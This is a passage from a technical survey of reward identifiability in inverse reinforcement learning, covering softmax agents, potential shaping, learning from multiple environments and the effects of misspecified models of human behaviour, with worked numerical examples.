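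If A is now made inescapable, so that switch is still available there but leads back to A, the agent under the flat reward still chooses each action half the time at both A and B. Under the deposit reward, switching at A gives 9 less reward than staying, and both actions lead back to A, so the agent stays with odds of $e^9$ to 1, or about 99.99% of the time. At B it now stays about five times in six, because it can't return once it leaves.

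The deposit fits the agent's coin tosses exactly, however many the learner watches, though most people would probably find the flat reward more believable.

### The same theorem in econometrics

Economists had this result two decades earlier. Kang traces it to a 2002 paper on dynamic discrete choice by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. They proved that two reward functions that produce the same choice probabilities, with the same dynamics and discount factor, differ only by $v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')$ for some function $v$. Since hidden Gumbel shocks and an entropy bonus lead to the same behaviour, this is the theorem of Cao and colleagues in different terms. This equivalence also means the ambiguity is the same whether the agent really makes mistakes or only seems to because the observer can't see all of its reasons.

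Recent work has restated and extended the theorem without weakening it. Van der Laan and colleagues state it for both fields at once. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for continuous states, then use a least-squares criterion to select one reward. They explain in the paper that this only picks a representative from the set of rewards that fit, although their abstract describes it as resolving the ambiguity.

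In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend the identifiability results to very general state and action spaces. They also prove that, for rewards built from a fixed list of features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to one over the number of recorded trajectories. They measure this error by the curvature of the loss function, so an error counts only as far as it makes the fit worse, and the distance between two sets of weights that produce the same policy is zero. The result therefore does not show that more data would distinguish between such weights.

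### Potential shaping

The free function has a well-known relative. *Potential shaping* takes an arbitrary function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for every step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Ng and Russell, together with Daishi Harada, introduced it in 1999 and proved that it never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the dynamics. The reason is that the extra terms cancel along a trajectory. The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ on its first step and loses $\Phi(s_1)$ on the next, when it counts for $\gamma$ times as much. Carrying on like this, only the very first term is left:

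$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every trajectory from the same starting state gains or loses the same amount, so the agent has no reason to change its behaviour. The deposit is an example, with $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=-10$.

Setting $\Phi=-v$ turns the free part of the theorem into potential shaping, with one difference. Potential shaping depends on the state where the agent actually arrives, while $r(s,a)$ can only contain an average over the states where it might arrive. That average depends on the dynamics at the time it was computed. In the two-state example, potential shaping would apply the penalty only when the agent reached B. Once A became inescapable, the penalty would never apply, and the agent would choose each action at A with equal probability, as before. The reward $r(s,a)$ penalizes pressing switch whether or not the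 agent reaches B.

### Redistribution over next states

If the reward may depend on the next state, the learner faces a further ambiguity. Suppose the commuter's bus is early on half the mornings and late on the rest. The commuter may be indifferent and give every bus trip 0 points, or may give an early bus 5 points and a late one $-5$. The commuter has to choose before finding out whether the bus is early, so only the average reward affects the choice, and it is 0 in both cases. If the bus company then makes every bus early, the indifferent commuter still takes the bus on 4% of mornings, while the other takes it on 87%.

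Skalse and Abate call two rewards a *redistribution over next states* of each other if they have the same average for every state and action:

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,R_1(s,a,s')=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s').$$

A step with probability zero doesn't affect the average, so its reward can be anything. Before A became inescapable, the agent never remained at A after pressing switch there. The record therefore contains no evidence about the reward for that step, and any answer to whether the agent would have to pay the deposit is an assumption.

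Skalse and Abate prove that, for both kinds of noisy agent, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and redistribution over next states. If the reward must keep the form $r(s,a)$, redistribution alone cannot change it, and shaping alone can use only constant potentials. Together they allow any potential, because redistribution can replace the shaping term with its average over next states. This is how the deposit became a charge for pressing switch.

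With next states included, the two-state reward consists of eight numbers. The agent's policy still supplies only two.

### Questions that the policy can answer

This ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the learner watched the agent. Potential shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, and redistribution doesn't change expected returns. As Skalse and Abate point out, all the rewards that fit the noisy behaviour therefore rank policies in the same order. Optimal behaviour, by contrast, almost never determines that order.

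The learner can even work out how much better one policy is than another, without choosing a value function. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that using $\log\pi$ as the reward gives the right difference in expected return between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same.

The learner can also predict what the agent will do if it loses some of its options, as when a platform withdraws a product or a hospital stops offering a treatment. If the city bans cars, the commuter will cycle on 73% of mornings and take the bus on 27%, and every reward that fits the observed behaviour gives this same prediction.

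In the walled corridor, a softmax agent's record therefore shows whether the agent would rather stay at y or go back to z once it can no longer reach x, which an optimal agent's record did not show. This holds as long as the wall removes the option of moving towards x. If the agent can still choose that move but walks into the wall, the prediction may again depend on which reward the learner picked.

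This detail can change behaviour substantially, as the two-state example shows. Suppose that A becomes inescapable because the agent loses the option to switch there. Under both the flat reward and the deposit reward, the agent then stays at B about five times in six. If the switch action had remained at A but done nothing, the agent would have stayed at B only half the time under the flat reward. The difference comes from the entropy bonus, which an agent stuck at A still gets for varying its choice between two equivalent actions but loses when only one action is left.

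### When the dynamics or the discount factor change

Skalse and Abate illustrate a change in dynamics with a grid that has a slippery floor. An agent that steps right lands directly to the right or on either of the two squares diagonally to the right, each with probability one third, and the other directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 point for landing anywhere to the right and $-1$ for landing anywhere to the left. Another gives $-1$ for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing diagonally to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Under both rewards, stepping right is worth 1 on average, stepping left is worth $-1$, and stepping up or down is worth 0. Once the floor dries and the agent always moves straight, the first reward favours stepping right and the second favours stepping left.

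Potential shaping that has no effect on behaviour at one discount factor can change behaviour at another. The deposit is fair at $\gamma=0.9$, but a more patient agent with $\gamma=0.95$ would gain by paying in, and a less patient one with $\gamma=0.8$ would lose. If the amounts are large, even a tiny change in the discount factor can matter. A loan that pays out 900 now and costs 1,000 at the next step makes no difference to an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, but it is worth 10 points to one with a factor of 0.89.

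Skalse and Abate state the problem in general using a distance between rewards, which is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In the original environment, any two rewards that fit a noisy policy are at distance 0. After any change in the dynamics, even in a single state, the feasible reward set includes pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. These results hold for every policy the learner could observe, so none guarantees that a reward learned from it will transfer safely.

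These are worst-case results. They establish that such pairs exist, but not that a typical reward from the set would fail in the new environment, or how often a particular algorithm would pick one that does. The damage from a small change also depends on very large rewards that almost cancel. If all rewards had to be between $-10$ and 10, the repayment in the loan could be at most 20, and the change from 0.9 to 0.89 would shift the balance by no more than 0.2 points. Such a limit helps less when the change is large. The deposit reward stays within the same limits, but it still turns a 50-50 choice into a near certainty once A is inescapable.

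Skalse and Abate discuss restrictions of this sort. If the learner knows that only one transition has a non-zero reward, for example, no two candidates differ by potential shaping, and the theorem about discount factors no longer applies. A restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. They also sketch a version of the analysis in which the true reward comes from a known probability distribution and the learner only has to be right with high probability, but they leave most of it to future work.

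## When the reward can be recovered

A softmax agent's behaviour in one environment determines its reward except for one free number per state. These numbers make up the function $v$ in the formula from the previous section:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

A learner that finds $v$ up to a constant has also found the reward up to a constant, which is the most that can be learned from behaviour alone. To find $v$, the learner can assume something about the reward or watch the agent in a second environment.

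### A reference action with a known reward

Suppose the learner knows what one action $a_0$ is worth in every state. Economists often treat an "outside option", such as buying nothing, in this way and set its reward to zero. If the known reward is $g(s)$, the formula for $a_0$ becomes

$$v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_0)\,v(s')=g(s)-\lambda\log\pi(a_0\mid s).$$

This gives one equation and one unknown per state, and discounting guarantees a unique solution. The learner then knows every reward exactly, including the constant. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a more general version in which the learner knows the average reward in each state under some fixed "anchor" policy, such as always taking $a_0$.

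The equation has a solution for any policy and any $g$, so observing the agent can never reveal that the assumption is wrong. Even a small error in the assumption can make the result very wrong. Suppose the two-state agent that stays or switches with equal probability has the deposit reward, under which staying at B is worth 1 point more than staying at A. A learner that assumes staying is worth the same in both states is wrong by only 1 point, but it finds a constant $v$ and concludes that all four rewards are equal. It therefore misses the reward of $-9$ for entering B and the reward of $10$ for leaving. In general, an error of one point in $g$ can cause an error of up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ points in $v$, which is 10 points here.

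### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward is $R(s)$, all actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so only the future can explain why the agent prefers one of them. Subtracting the formula for action $b$ from the formula for action $a$ gives

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\left[P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,b)\right]v(s').$$

The agent's choices now reveal differences in $v$ between its possible next states. Cao and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when these differences determine $v$ up to a constant.

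When actions have deterministic outcomes, the learner can recover the reward if and only if all the states are linked, directly or through other states. Two states are directly linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state. In the corridor z–y–x, an agent at y can go to any of the three states, so they are all linked. The learner can therefore recover $R(y)$ relative to the other two rewards from a softmax agent's behaviour, whereas an optimal agent's behaviour was consistent with any $R(y)$ from $-90$ to 10.

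The condition fails for a worker who goes to one of two offices every morning and to one of two flats every evening. Each flat leads only to the two offices and each office only to the two flats, so no state leads to both a flat and an office. An observer can learn which flat and which office the worker prefers, but not whether the worker would rather be at home or at work. Adding 5 points to the reward for each flat would not change the worker's behaviour, because the worker spends every other step in a flat whatever they choose.

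Justin Fu and colleagues published a similar condition in 2018 for adversarial IRL, which has to split its learned score into a reward and a value. Cao and colleagues warn that some readings of that condition are too weak. For example, if the agent has only one action, its behaviour reveals nothing about its reward, even if random transitions link all the states.

The assumption that reward depends only on the state can conflict with the data, unlike the assumption about a reference action. In the two-state example, it requires the odds of staying at A to equal the odds of switching at B, since both actions lead to A. An agent that stays 80% of the time in both states must therefore care about its actions as well as its state. But the agent with the deposit reward passes this check even though its reward is not state-only, and the learner again concludes that the agent is indifferent.

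### A known deadline

The third assumption is that the agent acts until a known deadline and its reward function doesn't change along the way. Its policy does change, because it has less and less future to consider. At the last decision, only immediate rewards matter, apart from any final reward for the state in which the agent ends up. If there is no final reward, then

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi_{\text{last}}(a\mid s)+V_{\text{last}}(s),$$

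where $V_{\text{last}}$ is the soft value at the last decision. This is the only unknown. One decision earlier, the agent also takes $V_{\text{last}}$ into account, so the change in its behaviour between the two decisions is evidence about $V_{\text{last}}$.

In the two-state example, an agent with the flat reward chooses each action half the time up to the deadline. An agent with the deposit reward does the same until the last decision. It is then too late to get a deposit back, so the agent stays if it is at A and leaves if it is at B, with odds of about 8,000 to 1 in either case.

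Kim and colleagues analysed this case in 2021 for environments where actions have certain outcomes and there is no final reward. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random outcomes and to any final reward that the learner knows. Their result has two conditions:

- *Full access.* At the last decision, the agent could be in any state, given where it started.
- *Full action-rank.* For each possible sequence of actions, calculate the expected discounted time that the agent spends in each state. With $N$ states, this gives a list of $N$ numbers per sequence, and $N$ of these lists must be linearly independent.

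The learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the environment has full access at some horizon and full action-rank.

When each action has only one possible outcome, the conditions are often easy to meet. If the agent can stay where it starts and can reach every state within $d$ steps, then $d+1$ decisions are enough. An agent that starts at z in the corridor needs three decisions. An agent that can never stay put needs round trips whose lengths have no common factor greater than 1. In a three-state example from Cao and colleagues, the agent can return to its start in two steps or three, and a horizon of seven is long enough.

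The reward can't be recovered in the example of the worker with two flats and two offices because the environment is periodic. A worker who starts in a flat is always in a flat after an even number of steps, so there is no time at which all four states are possible. The total discounted time at home is also the same for every sequence of choices, so the worker's choices don't show what being at home is worth, whatever the deadline.

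The learner needs many complete runs because the policy differs at each decision. It must also assume the correct final reward. Suppose an agent's only reward is 10 points for finishing at A. It chooses each action half the time until the last decision, then heads for A with odds of 8,000 to 1. The agent with the deposit reward behaves the same way, for any number of decisions. A learner that wrongly assumes there is no final reward will therefore infer the deposit reward and be off by as much as 10 points.

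### Why a second environment can be enough

Suppose the learner observes a softmax agent in two environments with the same states and actions and the same reward function $r(s,a)$. In the first, the learner can add $w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)w(s')$ to the reward, for any function $w$, without changing the predicted behaviour. In the second, with dynamics $\tilde P$ and discount factor $\tilde\gamma$, it can add an expression of the same form for any function $u$. A change that fits both sets of observations has to take both forms at once:

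$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=u(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s')\quad\text{for all }s,a.$$

Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if this equation forces $w$ or $u$ to be constant. They prove that the two policies then determine the reward up to a constant, provided some reward fits both. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the condition is $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknowns, so two environments will plausibly often be enough.

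The two-state example is small enough to check by hand. The table lists the changes to the reward that cannot be detected in each of three environments: the original, one where pressing switch in A leads back to A, so the agent can never leave, and one that differs from the original only in its discount factor.

| Reward for | Original, $\gamma=0.9$ | A inescapable, $\gamma=0.9$ | Original dynamics, $\gamma=0.5$ |
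|---|---|---|---|
| staying at A | $0.1\,w(A)$ | $0.1\,u(A)$ | $0.5\,u(A)$ |
| pressing switch at A | $w(A)-0.9\,w(B)$ | $0.1\,u(A)$ | $u(A)-0.5\,u(B)$ |
| staying at B | $0.1\,w(B)$ | $0.1\,u(B)$ | $0.5\,u(B)$ |
| pressing switch at B | $w(B)-0.9\,w(A)$ | $u(B)-0.9\,u(A)$ | $u(B)-0.5\,u(A)$ |

Suppose we use both the original environment and the one where A is inescapable. The first row gives $u(A)=w(A)$. The second row then gives $w(A)-0.9\,w(B)=0.1\,w(A)$, so $w(B)=w(A)$ and $w$ is constant.

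For the change of discount factor, the rows for staying give $u(A)=0.2\,w(A)$ and $u(B)=0.2\,w(B)$. Putting these into the second row gives $0.8\,w(A)=0.8\,w(B)$, so $w$ is constant again.

With the lower discount factor, the deposit and flat rewards lead to different behaviour, as they did in the previous section when A was inescapable. When $\gamma=0.5$, a payout of 10 at the next step is worth only 5 now, so an agent with the deposit reward stays at A about 98% of the time, while one with the flat reward still stays half the time.

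Cao and colleagues tested changing the discount factor on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. They gave the learner the agent's exact policy and ran the search from six random starting points. With only the policy for $\gamma=0.95$, the learned rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When the learner also had the policy for $\gamma=0.25$, it recovered the reward up to a constant every time, apart from small numerical errors.

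The result requires the reward to be the same in both environments. If the observations come from two people, they must want the same things and differ only in their circumstances or their patience. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest watching one person whose environment changes over time, which they consider especially relevant in economics and finance. If the rewards do differ, there may be no single reward that fits both policies, which would at least alert the learner to the difference.

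### The rank test

Rolland and colleagues turned the value-distinguishing condition into a calculation that a computer can do before anyone collects data. For each action $a$, let $P_a$ and $\tilde P_a$ be its transition matrices in the two environments. Stack the blocks for all the actions:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma P_{a_1} & I-\tilde\gamma \tilde P_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma P_{a_k} & I-\tilde\gamma \tilde P_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}.$$

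The matrix has $2n$ columns, and its rank is at most $2n-1$ because adding a constant to the reward does not change behaviour. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is exactly $2n-1$. Similar tests cover three or more environments.

Randomly generated environments tend to pass. Rolland and colleagues found the maximum rank, 35, in all 100 random problems they tried, each with 18 states and five actions. A pair of 10-by-10 grids also passed when the agent's moves went astray with probability 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other.

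If only the discount factor changes, the test is simpler. The learner stacks the differences $P_{a_1}-P_{a_i}$ between the first action and each of the others, and the stacked matrix must have rank $n-1$. Cao and colleagues found the same condition for state-only rewards in one environment. The example of the worker with two flats and two offices therefore fails this test too, so comparing patient workers with impatient ones won't show whether they like being at home. Changing the dynamics could show this, for example if one of the worker's actions now meant staying at home for the day.

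In practice the learner usually has to estimate the dynamics, and small errors can make an environment pass when it shouldn't. Suppose the two environments are in fact identical. A learner that estimates their dynamics separately will get slightly different matrices, and these will typically pass. Rolland and colleagues therefore look at the second-smallest singular value $\sigma$ of the estimated matrix, which measures how far it is from failing. If each estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one (in spectral norm), the true environments are certain to pass when

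$$\sigma>\epsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma,\tilde\gamma).$$

For instance, with four actions, discount factors of 0.9 and $\sigma=0.1$, $\epsilon$ must be below about 0.04. If the inequality fails, the learner can't conclude anything and needs better estimates.

### Rewards that behaviour never reveals

Rolland and colleagues also found a class of problems in which no number of environments is enough to recover the reward. In these problems, the next value of some part of the state depends only on that part's current value, not on the agent's action or the rest of the state. This part may affect everything else, and it may evolve differently in different environments.

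For example, suppose a commuter gets 5 extra points of reward on sunny days, however they travel. No choice makes sunshine more likely, so the extra points add the same amount to the expected return of every policy. The commuter behaves just like someone who doesn't care about the sun, in both dry and wet climates. An observer can still learn that rain makes cycling less attractive compared with driving, because that affects a choice. If the commuter could move to a sunnier city, the weather they experience would depend on their actions, and the condition would no longer hold.

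This ambiguity is harmless if the learner only wants to predict or advise the commuter in environments where no one can control the weather. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for such cases. A reward learned in two environments is safe to use in a third if observing the agent there would not narrow the feasible set further. Equivalently, adding the third environment must raise the rank of the stacked matrix by exactly $n$.

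One experiment tested this on a grid where a random wind pushes the agent. The learner watched four experts, each acting under a different distribution of wind directions. It did not recover the true reward, but the reward it found produced the right policy for a new wind distribution. Watching more experts did not improve the result.

A second experiment used a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model had 400 states, so the test required a rank of 799, but the actual rank was 552. The learned reward still predicted the firm's behaviour when productivity was 15 times as volatile as in the more volatile of the two observed environments. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the learner recovered the weights exactly. But this restriction assumes that the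 firm gets no reward for high productivity itself, which its behaviour could not have confirmed.

### Passing the test by a small margin

Two environments can pass the rank test and still be of little practical use for identifying the reward. Suppose the only change in the second environment of the two-state example is that pressing switch at A fails one time in a thousand. The equations again force $w$ to be constant, so in theory the two policies determine the reward. But in the second environment, an agent with the deposit reward stays at A on 50.12% of its visits, compared with 50% for an agent with the flat reward. The learner would need about 650,000 visits to A for this difference to be twice the typical sampling error. With fewer visits, it could easily mistake one reward for the other and be wrong by 10 points.

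A system of equations like this is *ill-conditioned*, meaning that small errors in the data cause large errors in the solution. Cao and colleagues measure this by dividing the system's largest singular value by its second smallest, and they expect that in practice this ratio will often have to be moderate.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the learner gets the reward backwards. The agent earns 1 point per step in one of two states and nothing in the other. In the first environment, its actions don't affect which state comes next. In the second, they have a tiny effect, of size $\beta$, in only one of the states. These environments pass the rank test for any $\beta$ above zero, but a learner that concludes that the agent *loses* a point in the good state still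 explains the first policy perfectly and the second almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent's action in one of the states fully determines the next state, a policy based on the reversed reward falls about 4.8 points short of the best return.

### Angles between environments

To measure how different two environments are, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the angle between the reward changes that go unnoticed in each. For dynamics $P$, these changes form a flat space

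$$U_P=\Big\{v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\ :\ v\text{ any function of the state}\Big\}.$$

In the two-state example, each environment has a plane of such changes. The two planes always share a line, because adding a constant to every reward does not affect behaviour in either environment. The first *principal angle* between the planes is therefore zero, and the second, $\theta_2$, is the angle at which they meet along that line. In larger problems, $\theta_2$ is the smallest principal angle after excluding the constant changes. It is above zero exactly when the environments pass the rank test.

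The angle $\theta_2$ is about 32 degrees when the original two-state environment is paired with the one where A is inescapable, and about 0.02 degrees when it is paired with the one where the switch fails one time in a thousand.

Suppose the learned reward makes both observed policies optimal to within $\hat\varepsilon$ points of return. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learner that plans with this reward in *any* new dynamics loses at most

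$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma_{\mathcal R}\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma_{\mathcal R}$ depend on the noise in the agent's choices, the range of possible rewards and the environment. Geometrically, each policy places the true reward close to a flat space, to within a small error. If the two spaces cross at a wide angle, the region close to both is small, but if they are nearly parallel, it is long and thin. The factor $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ is about 13 for the inescapable A and about 36 million for the switch that rarely fails.

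They tested this on another windy grid, with one expert facing a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more, which increased $\theta_2$. As $\theta_2$ grew, the learned reward came closer to the true one and worked better in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but with the agent's controls swapped.

The theorem also has a counterpart for a single environment. If rewards have a limited range and the new dynamics are close to the old ones, measured by the *largest* principal angle, then optimising a reward learned in one environment loses little return in the other. This complements the worst-case results of Skalse and Abate, in which even a tiny change in the dynamics can make two equally good candidate rewards rank policies in opposite orders. Their measure compares rankings and ignores the size of the differences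 in return. Both results can hold because reversing the ranking of policies with nearly equal returns makes little difference to the return achieved.

These bounds give weak numerical guarantees. For softmax agents, the bound for two environments contains the factor $\exp(2R/(\lambda(1-\gamma)))$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. With $R=1$, $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this is about 485 million. The factor grows as the agent makes fewer mistakes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that their conditions are sufficient for the worst case and may not be necessary, so the angle is probably more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting the actual loss.

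*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer measure for rewards built from known features. For each direction in which the reward could change, it calculates how strongly the agent's policy in a given environment would respond. If the response is zero, no amount of data from that environment helps, and if it is small, the learner needs many demonstrations. The paper's method also chooses where to request demonstrations, which a later section covers. Its transfer loss falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds of demonstrations. Under the 2024 guarantee, the loss falls only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many.

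### Using an estimated reward in a new environment

With limited data, how a learner transfers a reward to a new environment also matters. Hao and colleagues study a learner that has recordings of an expert in one environment, such as a test track, and recordings of how a second environment, such as city streets, responds to actions. Neither set of recordings includes rewards. An anchor fixes the free function, so in principle the reward is known.

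The obvious method is to estimate the reward from the expert's data, then plan in the new environment as if the estimate were exact. Any error in the estimate then carries over into the plan. Hao and colleagues propose solving the equations for both environments together, so that the reward estimate can adjust to what matters in the new one. They prove that small errors in solving the first environment's equations then cancel to first order. If such an error shrinks to a tenth, its effect on the new values shrinks to roughly a hundredth, compared with a tenth under the two-stage method. Other sampling errors remain, and the joint method requires the expert's data to cover the situations that matter in the new environment. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

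The joint method needs less data but does not remove ambiguity. With unlimited data, both methods give the same answer, which can be wrong if the anchor is wrong.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

The theorem about two environments assumes that the reward has the form $r(s,a)$, so it does not depend on the next state. Cao and colleagues point out that this assumption loses no generality within one environment, because the learner can replace a reward $R(s,a,s')$ with its average over next states. But that average depends on the dynamics, so it generally differs between environments with different dynamics, and the two environments then no longer share a reward of the required form.

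For example, the commuter who gives an early bus 5 points and a late one $-5$ takes the bus far more often once every bus is early. In this one-step problem, no single reward $r(a)$ fits the policies both before and after that change, so the learner would at least detect that something was wrong.

In the two-state example, the learner might not notice. If the agent pays the deposit only when it arrives at B, it behaves just like an agent with the flat reward, even once A is inescapable, so the learner can no longer use that environment to tell the two rewards apart. No other change in the dynamics would help, because this version of the deposit is pure potential shaping, which the learner can detect only if the discount factor changes. For the same reason, confusing the two rewards does no harm if the learner only wants to use the reward in environments with the old discount factor.

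The harmful part of the ambiguity is redistribution over next states, and removing it can take many environments. In a grid with 100 squares and four actions, if any square could follow any other, the reward would consist of 40,000 numbers. Potential shaping accounts for 100 of them, and a policy in one environment supplies only 300, so the learner would need at least 133 environments to determine the rest. Changing only the discount factor doesn't help with redistribution, because the average reward for each action stays the same and the learner still can't determine how it divides among the possible outcomes.

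A learner that knows which outcomes matter can avoid much of this by making "arrived early" and "arrived late" separate states and assuming that the reward depends only on the state. The commuter's choices as the buses become more reliable are then evidence of how much the commuter values arriving early. The assumption has a drawback here too, since it is false for a commuter who simply dislikes buses.

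## How a wrong model of the agent differs from ambiguity

So far the learner has known how the agent turns its reward into behaviour, including whether it makes mistakes, how patient it is and what options it has. With people, a learner has to guess. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how human preferences lead to human behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. Nobody has such an account, so every behavioural model of a person is wrong to some degree.

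### What the learner assumes and what the agent does

Let $g$ be the rule by which the agent really turns its reward into a policy, and let $f$ be the rule that the learner assumes. The learner observes $g(R^*)$ and looks for rewards that would have produced the same behaviour under its own rule:

$$\{R : f(R)=g(R^*)\}.$$

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) uses $f$ for the learner's assumed model of how rewards produce behaviour and $g$ for the true one. The reward is ambiguous if $f$ maps several rewards to the same behaviour, which can happen even if $f=g$. The model is misspecified if $f\neq g$.

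If $f=g$, the set always contains the true reward, however wide the set is. If $f\neq g$, the set contains the true reward only when the two rules agree on that reward. Otherwise the set excludes the true reward, and it may be wide, narrow or empty.

For example, suppose someone steals the commuter's bicycle and the learner doesn't know. The commuter's rewards are still 3 for driving, 1 for cycling and 0 for the bus, and $\lambda$ is still 1. The commuter now drives on 95% of mornings and takes the bus on 5%. The learner thinks the commuter could cycle but chooses not to. After a thousand mornings without a bicycle trip, the learner can be 95% confident that cycling is worth at least 2.7 points less than the bus, when cycling is really worth 1 point more. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that mistakes about an agent's options can be catastrophic.

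More data reduces a learner's uncertainty about an ambiguous reward only until the learner has narrowed the candidates down to the feasible set. If its model of the agent is wrong, however, more data can keep making the learner more certain of a wrong answer, so we can't judge from its confidence whether the model is right.

Ambiguity and a wrong model of the agent can occur together. Suppose an optimal commuter likes cycling best but drives every day because their bicycle was stolen. A learner that doesn't know about the theft accepts every reward under which driving is best. There are infinitely many such rewards, and the true one isn't among them.

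### Nine days to write a paper

A wrong model of how people treat the future can be just as misleading. Suppose Alice has nine days to write a paper. She loses 1 point on the day she does the work and later receives a reward $R$, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. The learner knows about the 1-point loss and has to infer $R$.

If Alice were perfectly rational, she would write the paper on the first day or not at all, since she gains nothing by waiting. But many people care about a task and still leave it until the last minute. A common explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $t$ days away counts for $1/(1+kt)$ of its value. A short delay then matters much more if it starts today than if it starts far in the future.

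Let $k=1$ and $R=2.5$, with $R$ arriving the day after Alice works. Working today is worth $-1+2.5/2=0.25$ to her. Working tomorrow is worth $-1/2+2.5/3\approx0.33$, so she waits. The next day she makes the same calculation and waits again. On the ninth day she can't put it off any longer, and since 0.25 is better than nothing, she writes the paper.

After Alice has waited six days, a learner that assumes a rational agent with some unknown amount of softmax noise is wrongly very confident that $R$ is below 1, which would mean that she doesn't care enough about the paper to write it. When she writes it, the learner's estimate jumps back to roughly where it started, because it attributes the whole episode to noise. A learner that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care.

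After six days, the second learner has a wider range of answers than the first, but its range still includes the truth.

### Does a smoker value smoking?

It isn't always clear what the true reward is. For example, Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were an addiction treatment that always worked. He may be in denial about the health effects, or he may think he would start again anyway. A learner that assumes Bob acts on his preferences will conclude that he values smoking, and this conclusion will predict his behaviour well in many situations. More data won't change it, even data from endless hypothetical situations. Yet if a machine were supposed to help Bob, most of us would not want it to offer him cigarettes at random moments.

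One objection is that this example relies on a confused idea of "true" values. On this view, Bob does prefer to smoke, and his belief that he would prefer not to is mistaken. People who dislike some of their own preferences often say that those preferences aren't really theirs, but they still have them.

The objection is fair, and Bob's behaviour can't settle it. The learner's model may be correct if $R^*$ stands for whatever Bob's choices pursue, but it is wrong if $R^*$ stands for what he would choose after careful reflection, because addiction then makes his actions depart from his reward. Someone has to decide which of these the learner should infer before it can be right or wrong about $f$. The procrastination example is less open to this objection, since Alice does write the paper in the end.

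### Which errors are harmless

A learner with a wrong model of the agent can still infer the right reward. Skalse and Abate call $f$ *robust* to $g$ if a learner that assumes $f$ always infers a reward equivalent to the true one when $g$ produced the data. They also require that the same holds when $f$ produced the data, and that $f$ can produce any behaviour that $g$ can.

The main tool is a short lemma. If $f$ can explain whatever the agent does, then an agent with reward $R$ behaves as the learner would expect of an agent with some reward $t(R)$, so $g(R)=f(t(R))$. The learner will infer $t(R)$ or a reward it can't distinguish from $t(R)$, so the error is harmless exactly when $t(R)$ is always equivalent to $R$.

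A wrong noise level passes this test. If the true $\lambda$ is 3 and the learner assumes 1, it infers rewards of 1, 1/3 and 0 for a commuter whose rewards are actually 3, 1 and 0. The inferred numbers are wrong, but they still rank every policy correctly.

If the learner needs the whole ranking of policies to be right, a softmax model tolerates no other error. Two rewards rank all policies alike only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution over next states and a positive change of scale. Of these, only the change of scale affects a softmax agent's behaviour, so only it can make $g$ differ from $f$, and it has the same effect as a change in the noise. This holds for both versions of softmax choice.

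A learner that only needs the best policy can tolerate a less accurate model of the agent. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it will find the correct optimal policies for any agent that takes every action with nonzero probability and the optimal actions most often. Suppose the commuter drives on 60% of mornings and otherwise tosses a coin between the bicycle and the bus. The learner correctly concludes that driving is best, though it wrongly rates the other two as equally good.

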